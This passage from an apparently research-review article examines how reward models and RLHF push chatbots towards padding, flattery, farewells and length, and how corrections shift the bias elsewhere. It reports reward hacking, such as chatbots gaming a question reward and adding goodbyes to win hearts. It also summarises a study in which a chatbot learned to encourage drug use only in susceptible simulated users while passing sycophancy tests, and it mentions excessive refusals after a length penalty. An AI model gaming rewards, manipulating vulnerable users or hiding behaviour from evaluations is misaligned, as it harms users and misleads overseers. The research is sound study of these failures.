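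*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis by researchers at Meta, suggests that the human preference for agreement is weaker still. It used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. In most pairs from two of the sets, and in a plurality from the third, both answers agreed with the user equally. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries.

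Some of this preference is reasonable, since people should prefer an answer that agrees with them when they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference was often largest in such cases, but not always. When Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often on such claims.

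The evidence on flattery is therefore weaker than the evidence on length. Verhoeven and colleagues found that sycophancy features as a group explained little about what their reward models got right or wrong.

### What people reward when length is held constant

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used software to find how paired answers typically differ, without choosing the features in advance. Across seven preference datasets, they estimated how much each difference affected an answer's chances of being preferred, after adjusting for word count. These are correlations in ordinary data, so an unmeasured difference between the answers could still explain a result.

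Across the datasets, human raters consistently favoured direct answers that stayed on topic, which counts against the idea that they simply like padding. In HH-RLHF, giving advice without asking a clarifying question raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 7 percentage points. This fits the theoretical argument that judging one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions, although the raters may also have disliked unnecessary questions.

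People disagreed about chattiness. Votes in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured an informal tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis. Raters in another dataset, PRISM, disliked that tone, and this was the largest effect in PRISM among the features that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. On Reddit, readers preferred anecdotes and encouragement to practical guidance. Companies that follow the same method could end up with reward models that differ greatly in chattiness if they train on different sources.

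### Tracing the bias and training it away

To find where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. But in the matched pairs, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. Jargon may do better in the training data because well-informed answers tend to contain it.

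The explanation works less well for length. In the training data, length had roughly the same relationship with human choices as in the matched pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter answer, so these labels alone don't explain why the reward models scored longer answers higher. The bias may come from training data outside the sample, or from the language models that the developers turned into reward models.

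To reduce the biases, the researchers trained the reward models further on new pairs of answers. They started with pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add that feature to the losing answer. These pairs taught the reward models to prefer the original winner to the altered loser. The researchers made 500 to 1,000 pairs for each feature and in some cases added examples from Chatbot Arena.

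Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The averages hide large differences between the features, as the changes in percentage points show (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
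|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The reward models' agreement with people improved almost entirely on vagueness and jargon. The models also chose the longer version less often, but it is unclear whether they got better at predicting which long answers people liked. Miscalibration on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The reward models already favoured sycophantic answers no more than people did, so pushing them further against sycophancy had little to correct.

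A weakness of the method is that GPT-4o added the unwanted feature to an already rejected answer, so a reward model could often rank the new pair correctly without learning anything about the feature. Pairing an answer with a padded copy of itself would better isolate the feature.

### The missing test of closing offers

Nobody appears to have published a matched-pair test of closing offers. This is a serious gap, because the theory's predictions about them depend on the difference in score between the same answer with and without a closing offer, which nobody seems to have reported.

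The test would be simpler than the ones above because an experimenter could delete the closing offer or opening compliment and leave the rest of the answer unchanged, without having GPT-4o rewrite anything. With a reward model like Nikulkov's, the experimenter could even measure the effect within a single answer by comparing the running score at the end of the useful text with the score at the end of the offer.

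Human preferences would be harder to measure, because detecting slight ones requires many judgements. With 100 pairs, the margin of error around an even split is about 10 percentage points, so a study of that size would usually miss a 55–45 preference. An 80% chance of detecting one at the usual 5% significance level requires nearly 800 pairs. Likewise, the finding that people chose sycophantic answers "about half the time" does not rule out a preference strong enough to affect training.

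The existing results are mixed. People's preference for direct answers and the lower score for "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" suggest that adding text after a complete answer could lower its rating. The popularity of a warm, informal tone in Chatbot Arena suggests that a friendly last line could raise it.

### From a score to a habit

Even a perfect test of closing offers would measure a preference in the reward model, which may not carry over to a chatbot's behaviour. Skew, like a simple tally of labellers' choices, also ignores the size of the differences. A reward model could score the longer version 0.01 points higher in 60% of pairs and 1 point lower in the other 40%. Gentle training on that score would tend to make answers shorter, despite the 60% skew.

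The effect also depends on what the chatbot already writes and on how the developer uses the score. Sharma and colleagues measured how often a chatbot went along with a user who named the wrong author of a famous poem. This became less common when they used the reward model for Claude 2 to choose the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier version of Claude, but more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The chatbot was already making the mistake before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably also contributed.

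## Experiments that train chatbots on a score and record what they add

Training experiments test whether a reward model's preferences carry over into a chatbot's replies. The simplest compare a chatbot's replies before and after training on a score. The strongest experiments train several chatbots in the same way, changing only the score used.

### Rewarding questions and cheerful users

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained small chatbots on a score they had written by hand. They first let people chat online with more than 40 simple chatbots, which had learned from film dialogue and Reddit, and recorded about 14,000 exchanges. They then trained new chatbots on these recordings alone.

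The score had seven parts. One depended only on the chatbot's own words and gave 0.5 points for a question word, such as "what" or "how", and another 0.5 for a question mark. Most of the others depended on the user: how positive the next message sounded, how many words it contained, how often it included "ha", and how long the conversation lasted. Jaques and colleagues noted that a chatbot could easily exploit the reward for questions.

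Chatbots trained without a KL penalty asked a question every turn and filled each reply to the limit of 30 tokens, often with nonsense. One reply began, "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". Chatbots trained with a KL penalty wrote more plausible sentences but became more polite and cheerful. The researchers had not planned to measure this, so afterwards they drew up lists of phrases to count, including "thanks", "have a great day", "you're right" and "glad".

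No part of the score rewarded these phrases. Presumably users in the recordings had reacted well to them, and the chatbot learned the connection during training. A chatbot trained only to make users type "ha" also became very supportive and cheerful. The KL penalty discouraged nonsense but did little to reduce stock pleasantries.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the work with about 45,000 exchanges. In one sample conversation, a user opens with "hey, what's up?" and the chatbot replies that it hopes the user has a great day. The team also trained eight chatbots on one reward each and had people rate them on five seven-point scales after chatting. The chatbot rewarded for its own positive language drew the most positive reactions during the chats but got the lowest total rating, 12.1 out of 35. A chatbot rewarded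 for not repeating itself got the highest, 15.5.

Each chatbot got only 40 ratings, so the scores had a margin of error of about 2 points and only the largest differences are informative. The results are still early evidence that a chatbot can please people from one message to the next without giving them a better conversation. When the team combined several rewards, the best chatbot scored 12.2, compared with 16.0 for the model they started from, and the trained chatbots were more repetitive than that model. All of these chatbots were far weaker than today's, and nobody counted their closing offers.

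### Length as a shortcut to a higher score

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used standard RLHF with learned reward models and asked how much of the improvement came from longer answers. They trained chatbots based on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, with 7 billion parameters, in three settings:

- WebGPT, a set of about 20,000 answer pairs in which people had judged long answers to general questions.
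- Stack, a set of 100,000 pairs from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites, where the answer with more upvotes counted as the better one.
- RLCD, a set of 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, in which a language model wrote both replies and had instructions to make one of them worse.

In all three, training made answers longer and raised the reward score. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Greater length can explain very little of an improvement within a band, so the average of these improvements estimates how much the answers gained in other ways. They then trained a second set of chatbots on a score that ignored content altogether:

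$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This score is highest when an answer is exactly $L$ tokens long, and the researchers set $L$ above the starting model's average answer length. They then used language models that simulate human raters to compare each trained chatbot's answers with the starting model's.

| Setting | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of score gain not due to length | Wins after training on the learned score | Wins after training on length alone |
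|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in score came from writing longer answers, and only about 2% was not due to length. That figure is rough because answers before and after training differed so much in length that few length bands contained both. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length was 15%. Stack answers were already near the length limit before training, so they had less room to raise their score by getting longer.

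The length-only chatbots won about as often as the ones trained on learned scores. The simulated raters may well have had a length bias, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only chatbot's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as those of the chatbot trained on the learned score. Picking the longest of eight drafts from the starting model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but these won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged rambling and repetition, so the chatbot had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. The experiment shows that the learned scores achieved little that a crude formula could not, but it doesn't establish that longer answers always win.

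Sample answers from the WebGPT chatbot show what training added. Before training, it answered a question about why adults don't roll out of bed in 29 words. Afterwards it used about 175, including filler such as a warning that falling out of bed might hurt and a closing summary that contradicted the opening. On another question, about which of four mixtures a magnet could separate, training corrected the answer but also padded it. The untrained chatbot wrongly chose paper and plastic cups, while the trained one correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and then spent most of its 150 or so words on the other options.

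In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, close to the 55–45 preference for closing offers in the earlier hypothetical example. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, and training more than doubled the length of the chatbot's answers. In the earlier example, the reward model captured a slight preference accurately and training amplified it, whereas here the reward model exaggerated the preference before the chatbot was trained on it. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model's confidence was low for most pairs and high mainly where it could use length to predict the choice.

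As a check, the researchers fitted a reward model to judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Longer answers scored slightly lower on this model, and a chatbot trained on its scores did not write longer answers. Whether reinforcement learning lengthens answers evidently depends on the score used.

### What has changed since 2023

Developers now watch for length bias, and some try to train it out of their reward models, but some correlation between length and score remains. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 for reward models that it describes as trained to have no length bias. These are well below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, although the two studies measured the correlation differently. Some correlation is reasonable, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

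Careful monitoring can keep replies short. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team at Meta filtered its preference pairs by how much the two replies differed in length and emoji count, and tracked both during training. The average reply stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens throughout.

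Training can also lengthen answers for reasons other than the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes answers that are often correct but keep getting longer "for no gain". It traces the problem to the way the training algorithm averages its updates over tokens, which can favour extra tokens even if the score doesn't. It recommends changing the averaging and adding a hard limit on length. If a chatbot grows wordier during reinforcement learning, that therefore doesn't prove its reward model is biased.

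### Meta's live test of heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta ran the experiment that comes closest to directly testing whether training on a score can make a chatbot pad its replies. They trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety scores, and only the weight on the heart score differed.

The team built the heart score by fitting a smaller model to a million replies from the Meta AI chatbot, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Because hearts are rare, the team over-sampled replies that received them until they made up a tenth of the data. Across ten earlier chatbots, none of them trained to attract hearts, the model's average score closely tracked changes in the rate of hearts from real users, with a correlation of 0.95.

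During training, the chatbot wrote four drafts for each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, subject to a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
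| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Replies ending in a follow-up question | – | about half as many | about half as many |
| Average length | – | +1% | −2% |

The 28% rise in hearts is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to about 19%. That interval may also be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that prompts are independent, and one user may have sent many of them.

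Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the one with the largest heart weight. Only differences between reward scores are meaningful, so the drops of 0.07 and 0.25 points are more informative than these percentages. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, labellers would prefer the answer from the version with no heart weight about 52% of the time against the middle version and 56% against the one with the largest weight. All these figures come from a reward model, and the live test did not ask users whether the replies had become less helpful.

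### How the farewells spread

The farewells arose because users tended to leave hearts as a parting gesture. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and the heart model came to favour farewells even mid-conversation.

The version with the largest heart weight sometimes answered gibberish with a goodbye, then said goodbye again each time the user typed more gibberish. Han and colleagues saw this repetition most often when the prompt was unclear. They saw none in the middle version and recorded it as free of visible reward hacking, even though its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled. A new habit that appears in 2% of replies is easy to miss when reading samples.

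The extra farewells were a drawback for users, and they probably accounted for little of the increase in hearts. If every additional "bye" had doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the version with the largest weight would have gained about 21 hearts per million replies, but it gained about 280. Most of the increase presumably came from its warmer tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

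The increase was also much smaller than the simple theory would suggest, though in the direction it predicted. A heart weight of 0.1 multiplied the odds of a "bye" by about 2.8. Under the exact solution for RLHF, tripling that weight would cube the multiplier, and about 14% of replies would contain the word, but only 2.8% did. Unlike the theory, Meta's procedure used separate prompts for each score, chose among only four drafts at a time and probably stopped well short of the optimum.

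Counting "bye" also misses some farewells. For example, the word never appears in the sample conversation where the chatbot answers a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day.

### Fewer closing questions and no extra length

The same training that added farewells also reduced closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?" Han and colleagues found that both versions with a heart weight ended replies with roughly half as many questions as the version without one. This fits the same mechanism, since a question invites the user to type an answer, whereas a warm farewell leaves little to do except react.

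This supports the theoretical point that a chatbot's padding depends on which reaction its developer rewards. The experiment does not show why the version with no heart weight asked twice as many closing questions. Asking them might have raised its helpfulness score, or the starting model might already have asked them often.

Some of the lost questions were useful. In one sample, a user reports having a bad day. The version without a heart weight ends its reply with "What's on your mind?" The version with a higher heart score drops that question and offers reassurance and a list of resources. The question was the better ending for someone who wanted to talk.

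The average length of replies barely changed. Han and colleagues had ensured this by checking beforehand that the heart model's scores had little correlation with length (0.10). A developer who monitored only length would have noticed nothing wrong. Much of the research on wordy chatbots, including that of Singhal and colleagues, measures length and would miss a chatbot that replaces useful words with pleasantries.

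Only the heart weight differed between the versions, so example answers and system prompts are poor explanations for the results. The main weakness is that Meta trained each version once, and two runs with identical settings can still turn out somewhat differently. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the two versions with a heart weight changed in the same direction on both farewells and closing questions. The experiment also used hearts, whereas companies more often rely on preference pairs, in which the timing of a goodbye does not raise its score.

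### Thumbs-up clicks and emojis

Meta's work on its social chatbots suggests that thumbs-up ratings have the same problem as hearts. Nie and colleagues found that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common. They compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. They also found that users tend not to give a thumbs-up when the chatbot asks an early clarifying question, but do give one to the concrete answer that follows. A model fitted to these clicks scored wordy replies above clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the good answer possible.

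Nie and colleagues concluded that predictions of such clicks were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They used the predictions only to help choose which drafts the next version of the chatbot would learn to imitate.

Their twelfth version shows over-optimisation in a live product. The reward model fitted to user conversations scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65% for successful versions. But in a week-long test with real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The twelfth version also used far more emojis than usual, but the emojis alone probably don't explain the failure, because the eleventh version had a similar spike and raised engagement per active user by 18.2%.

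The team then tried to find out where the emojis came from by removing them all from the text that the reward model scored, so that it could not reward them directly, and training the chatbot again. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to a cheerful tone, and emojis increased along with it. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, but it shows that a habit can grow during reinforcement learning even when it is removed from the text being scored.

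Politeness can also increase without any score for human approval. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small language models trained to get good results in negotiations. In one bargaining task, CaSiNo, the share of polite messages rose from 16% to 59%. Courtesy may help to close a deal, in which case it isn't padding. An increase in politeness during training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot has learned to flatter the people who grade it.

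### Simulated users and targeted behaviour

The experiments so far report averages over many users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked whether a chatbot could learn to treat users differently according to what each was likely to reward. They trained a small version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by another language model.

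In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. The researchers divided them into a susceptible group, who approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the rest, who approved of sound advice. The chatbot also had background information about each user. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

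The same process could apply to padding, though encouraging drug use is far more serious than adding an unwanted compliment. If some users reliably responded to teasers and others ignored them, training might produce a chatbot that used teasers mainly on the first group. A low average rate of teasers would then hide a high rate among the people most affected. No one appears to have tested this.

Williams and colleagues show what training on a given pattern of feedback can do, but not how often real people give such feedback. They wrote the pattern into the simulation, and the descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held without those hints, but the chatbot could still detect differences between susceptible users and the others. The researchers argue that the finding matters as long as a small minority of real users behave like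 the susceptible group. That seems plausible, though only data from real users could confirm it.

The researchers did not experiment on real users because doing so would have been expensive and, in these settings, potentially unethical. Both obstacles are less serious for studies of praise and closing offers. Simulated users would be a particularly poor substitute in those studies, because much depends on how people feel when a chatbot offers to make a table for the fiftieth time. Researchers would have to measure that in real users before they could simulate it.

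## What happens when the bias is taken out of the score

If a reward model's preference for extra words makes a chatbot wordy, removing that preference and repeating the training should shorten the chatbot's replies. Attempts to repair reward models are therefore useful causal tests, even when the researchers only wanted a better chatbot. Nearly all of these repairs target length, so they provide much less evidence about praise and closing offers.

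Subtracting points from the reward score for every word will shorten replies even if the original score had no length bias, so shorter replies don't prove the score was biased. A correction can also make a reward model look neutral in tests without changing the chatbot as intended. The best evidence comes from experiments that remove a measured bias, retrain the chatbot and check what else changed.

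### Subtracting points for length

The simplest correction is a length penalty. For an answer of $n$ words, the corrected score is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda n$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per word. Suppose a reward model gives the seven-word answer about the moons of Mars a score of 2.0 and the padded 34-word version 2.3. The padded answer wins, and a lead of 0.3 means that the reward model expects people to prefer it about 57% of the time. With a charge of 0.02 per word, the short answer loses 0.14 points and the padded one loses 0.68. The scores become 1.86 and 1.62, so the short answer now wins. Any charge above about 0.011 per word would reverse the result.

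The penalty is the same for useful words. If the 27 extra words warned of a dangerous drug interaction and raised the original score by 0.5, the answer without them would still score higher, because the penalty for them is 0.54.

### Separating length from the rest of the score

Other methods try to stop the reward model from relying on length in the first place. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two models together to predict which answer in each preference pair had won. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The helper had only 560 million, and the researchers added random noise to its input, so that it could still detect an answer's length but would have difficulty processing its meaning. Once the helper captures what length can predict, the main model gains little from learning to use length too. The researchers then discarded the helper and trained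 a chatbot on the main model's score.

People preferred this chatbot to one trained on an ordinary reward model about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 30 published corrections. It also wrote shorter replies. The method doesn't limit the helper to length, so the helper may also pick up other crude cues, perhaps even stock phrases such as "Great question!" if they are still recognisable through the noise.

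Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured the shape of the length bias before removing it. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then a small second model to predict an answer's score from its length alone. Finally, they trained the reward model further, rewarding it for predicting human choices and penalising it when its scores correlated with the second model's predictions. They alternated between training the two models so that the second could detect any remaining length effect.

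The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per word doesn't match this shape, because it keeps subtracting points at lengths where extra words no longer raise the reward model's score.

To test the effect on chatbots, Zhao and colleagues took 8,000 pairs of answers and replaced the human labels with each reward model's choices. They trained a separate chatbot on each set of labels. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

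| | Ordinary reward model | Length penalty | Fitted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 80.7% | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 56.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.1% | 70.5% | 69.8% |
| Average length of the trained chatbot's replies (tokens) | 254 | 227 | 174 |
| Wins against the starting model, adjusted for length | 58.6% | 57.7% | 62.2% |

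Only the labels differed between these chatbots, and the fitted correction made replies about 31% shorter. In a second model, with 9 billion parameters, it made them 29% shorter. This is good evidence that length bias in a reward model makes chatbots wordier. The quality comparison is weaker, because GPT-4 was the judge and the gains of a few percentage points are reported without margins of error.

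### Removing a direction inside the reward model

*One Bias After Another* describes a correction that needs no retraining of the reward model. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a list of thousands of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same maths questions, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from every new answer before computing its score:

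$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose the list had only two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, and verbosity lay along the first, $p = (1, 0)$. The result would be $(0, 4)$, so the score could no longer depend on the first number. The researchers call this nulling.

They tested it on five reward models using school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). The table gives the share of problems on which the reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after nulling.

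| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not tell right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar. It did well on the verbose answers only because they were long, and nulling returned its accuracy to chance. The other four models did worse on verbose correct answers, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Nulling narrowed these gaps, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was small enough to be due to chance.

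### Do newer reward models prefer short answers?

Taken alone, the table suggests that length bias has reversed. The developers of the newer models chose training data to remove the preference for long answers, and *One Bias After Another* concludes that such efforts can overcorrect.

In the same paper, however, longer answers still tended to score higher with all four newer models on RewardBench 2, an updated version of RewardBench. That comparison pools answers to different prompts, and some prompts may draw answers that are both longer and better. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score for the newer models was between −0.06 and 0.13 on general requests and within 0.03 of zero on maths problems. These figures matter more for training, which in effect compares answers to the same prompt.

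The results are consistent if the newer models give lower scores to padded text but slightly higher scores to answers that are long because they contain more. A language model had padded the verbose maths answers by rewriting each solution at two to three times its original length. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise. Either way, training on these scores should not encourage a chatbot to triple the length of a maths solution. A closing offer is a much smaller addition, and the researchers didn't test one.

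For the newer models, removing the bias made longer answers more likely to score well. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after the bias was removed. A chatbot trained on the corrected score might well write longer answers.

The researchers used the scores with the bias removed to choose the best of 64 drafts, but did not train any chatbots on them. On general requests, answers chosen this way won 51.5–54.4% of length-adjusted comparisons with answers chosen by the original scores for four of the five reward models, and 46.2% for the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from DeBERTa.

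Nulling failed on sycophancy, which the paper measures as agreement with an answer the user suggests. On one set of questions, it reduced the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced the rate at which the model accepted a correct suggestion after getting the question wrong itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction that nulling removed evidently represented agreement in general, whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

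Nulling worked much better on hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After nulling, the effect was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model. An opening compliment is more like this hedge than like agreement, because it is a stock phrase placed before an unchanged answer. Nulling might therefore remove a bonus for compliments too. Researchers could then retrain a chatbot without that bonus and count the compliments that remain, though nobody appears to have tried this.

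### Whether the pressure moves elsewhere

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting a score for one feature can lead training to exploit another. They call this reward bias substitution. Training still pushes the chatbot towards the highest score available, so if longer answers no longer score higher, some other feature may become the easiest way to raise the score.

The exact solution for RLHF shows when this should happen. If a developer adds a small charge of $\lambda$ per word, the average amount of any other feature $f$ in the chatbot's answers changes by roughly

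$$-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\operatorname{Cov}(f, n)$$

The covariance is positive for features that are more common in the chatbot's longer answers to a prompt, so a length penalty reduces them. The penalty increases features that are more common in the shorter answers, because their covariance is negative. Confidence could be one of these, since long answers often contain hedges and cutting them leaves a more confident answer. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, so nothing in the score counteracts the increase.

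Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule this out. They construct four cases that share a reward model, a correction and a set of test answers, and differ only in the chatbot that training starts from. Training succeeds without side effects in the first case and with a side effect in the second. In the third, the chatbot shifts to a different unwanted feature, and in the fourth, overcorrection lowers the quality of its answers. Every test on the fixed answers gives the same results in all four cases, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to examine what the chatbot writes after training and measure features that the correction did not target.

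The researchers then trained a chatbot with 3 billion parameters on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the nulling study. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The researchers subtracted 0, 0.04 or 0.08 points per token from the score, and repeated the training four times at each setting.

| | Before training | No penalty | 0.04 per token | 0.08 per token |
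|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in trivia answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The larger penalty shortened replies by 17%. It also made the chatbot slightly more confident and much less accurate on trivia, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Its confidence became a less reliable sign of whether it was right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them.

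The evidence that the pressure moved to confidence in particular is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, 15 from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. A heavy penalty may have damaged the chatbot, with the extra confidence a minor side effect. The trivia result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the score came to depend more on confidence during training, and they tested only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

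The experiment also gives little evidence that this reward model caused wordiness. Without a penalty, replies grew by only 12 tokens, although training cut answers off at 256 tokens, which limited how much they could grow.

Their broader warning about testing has firmer support. They re-examined a correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve to scores and lengths across many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 with all the answers pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 drafts, two of the five chose worse answers than before. Nulling did better in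 the same comparison, though its own developers ran the test.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift of the bias to another feature. For 12 of them, the published results showed better chatbots, but the researchers had not tracked features such as confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues also describe a test in which Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of length penalty to three other chatbots. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals, which a length penalty does not discourage.

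### What a length penalty would do to praise and closing offers

Neither experiment counted compliments or closing offers. The theory predicts that a per-word penalty will reduce long padding most, so the padding most likely to remain is whatever gains the most approval per word.

Suppose that each of the four additions below behaves like the closing offer in the earlier example, which added 0.2 to the score and went from 10% of answers to about 45% at $\beta = 0.1$. A charge of 0.02 per word would change the results as follows:

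| Addition | Words | Net effect on the score | Share of answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | 2 | +0.16 | 35% |
| "Want to know more?" | 4 | +0.12 | 27% |
| The remark about astronomers | 12 | −0.04 | 7% |
| The offer of a table of moons | 13 | −0.06 | 6% |

The penalty nearly eliminates the filler and the long offer but leaves the compliment more than three times as common as before training. A developer who tracked only average length would see a clear improvement, but the shorter replies would still often open with a compliment or close with a question. A brief teaser would also be more likely to remain than a specific, useful offer.

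In this example, the penalty doesn't make compliments more common than they would have been without it. It would do that only if compliments were more frequent in the chatbot's shorter answers. No one seems to have measured this, but there is some evidence about agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the chatbot and the post. Telling someone they are wrong usually takes some explaining, so a length penalty could nudge a chatbot towards endorsement.

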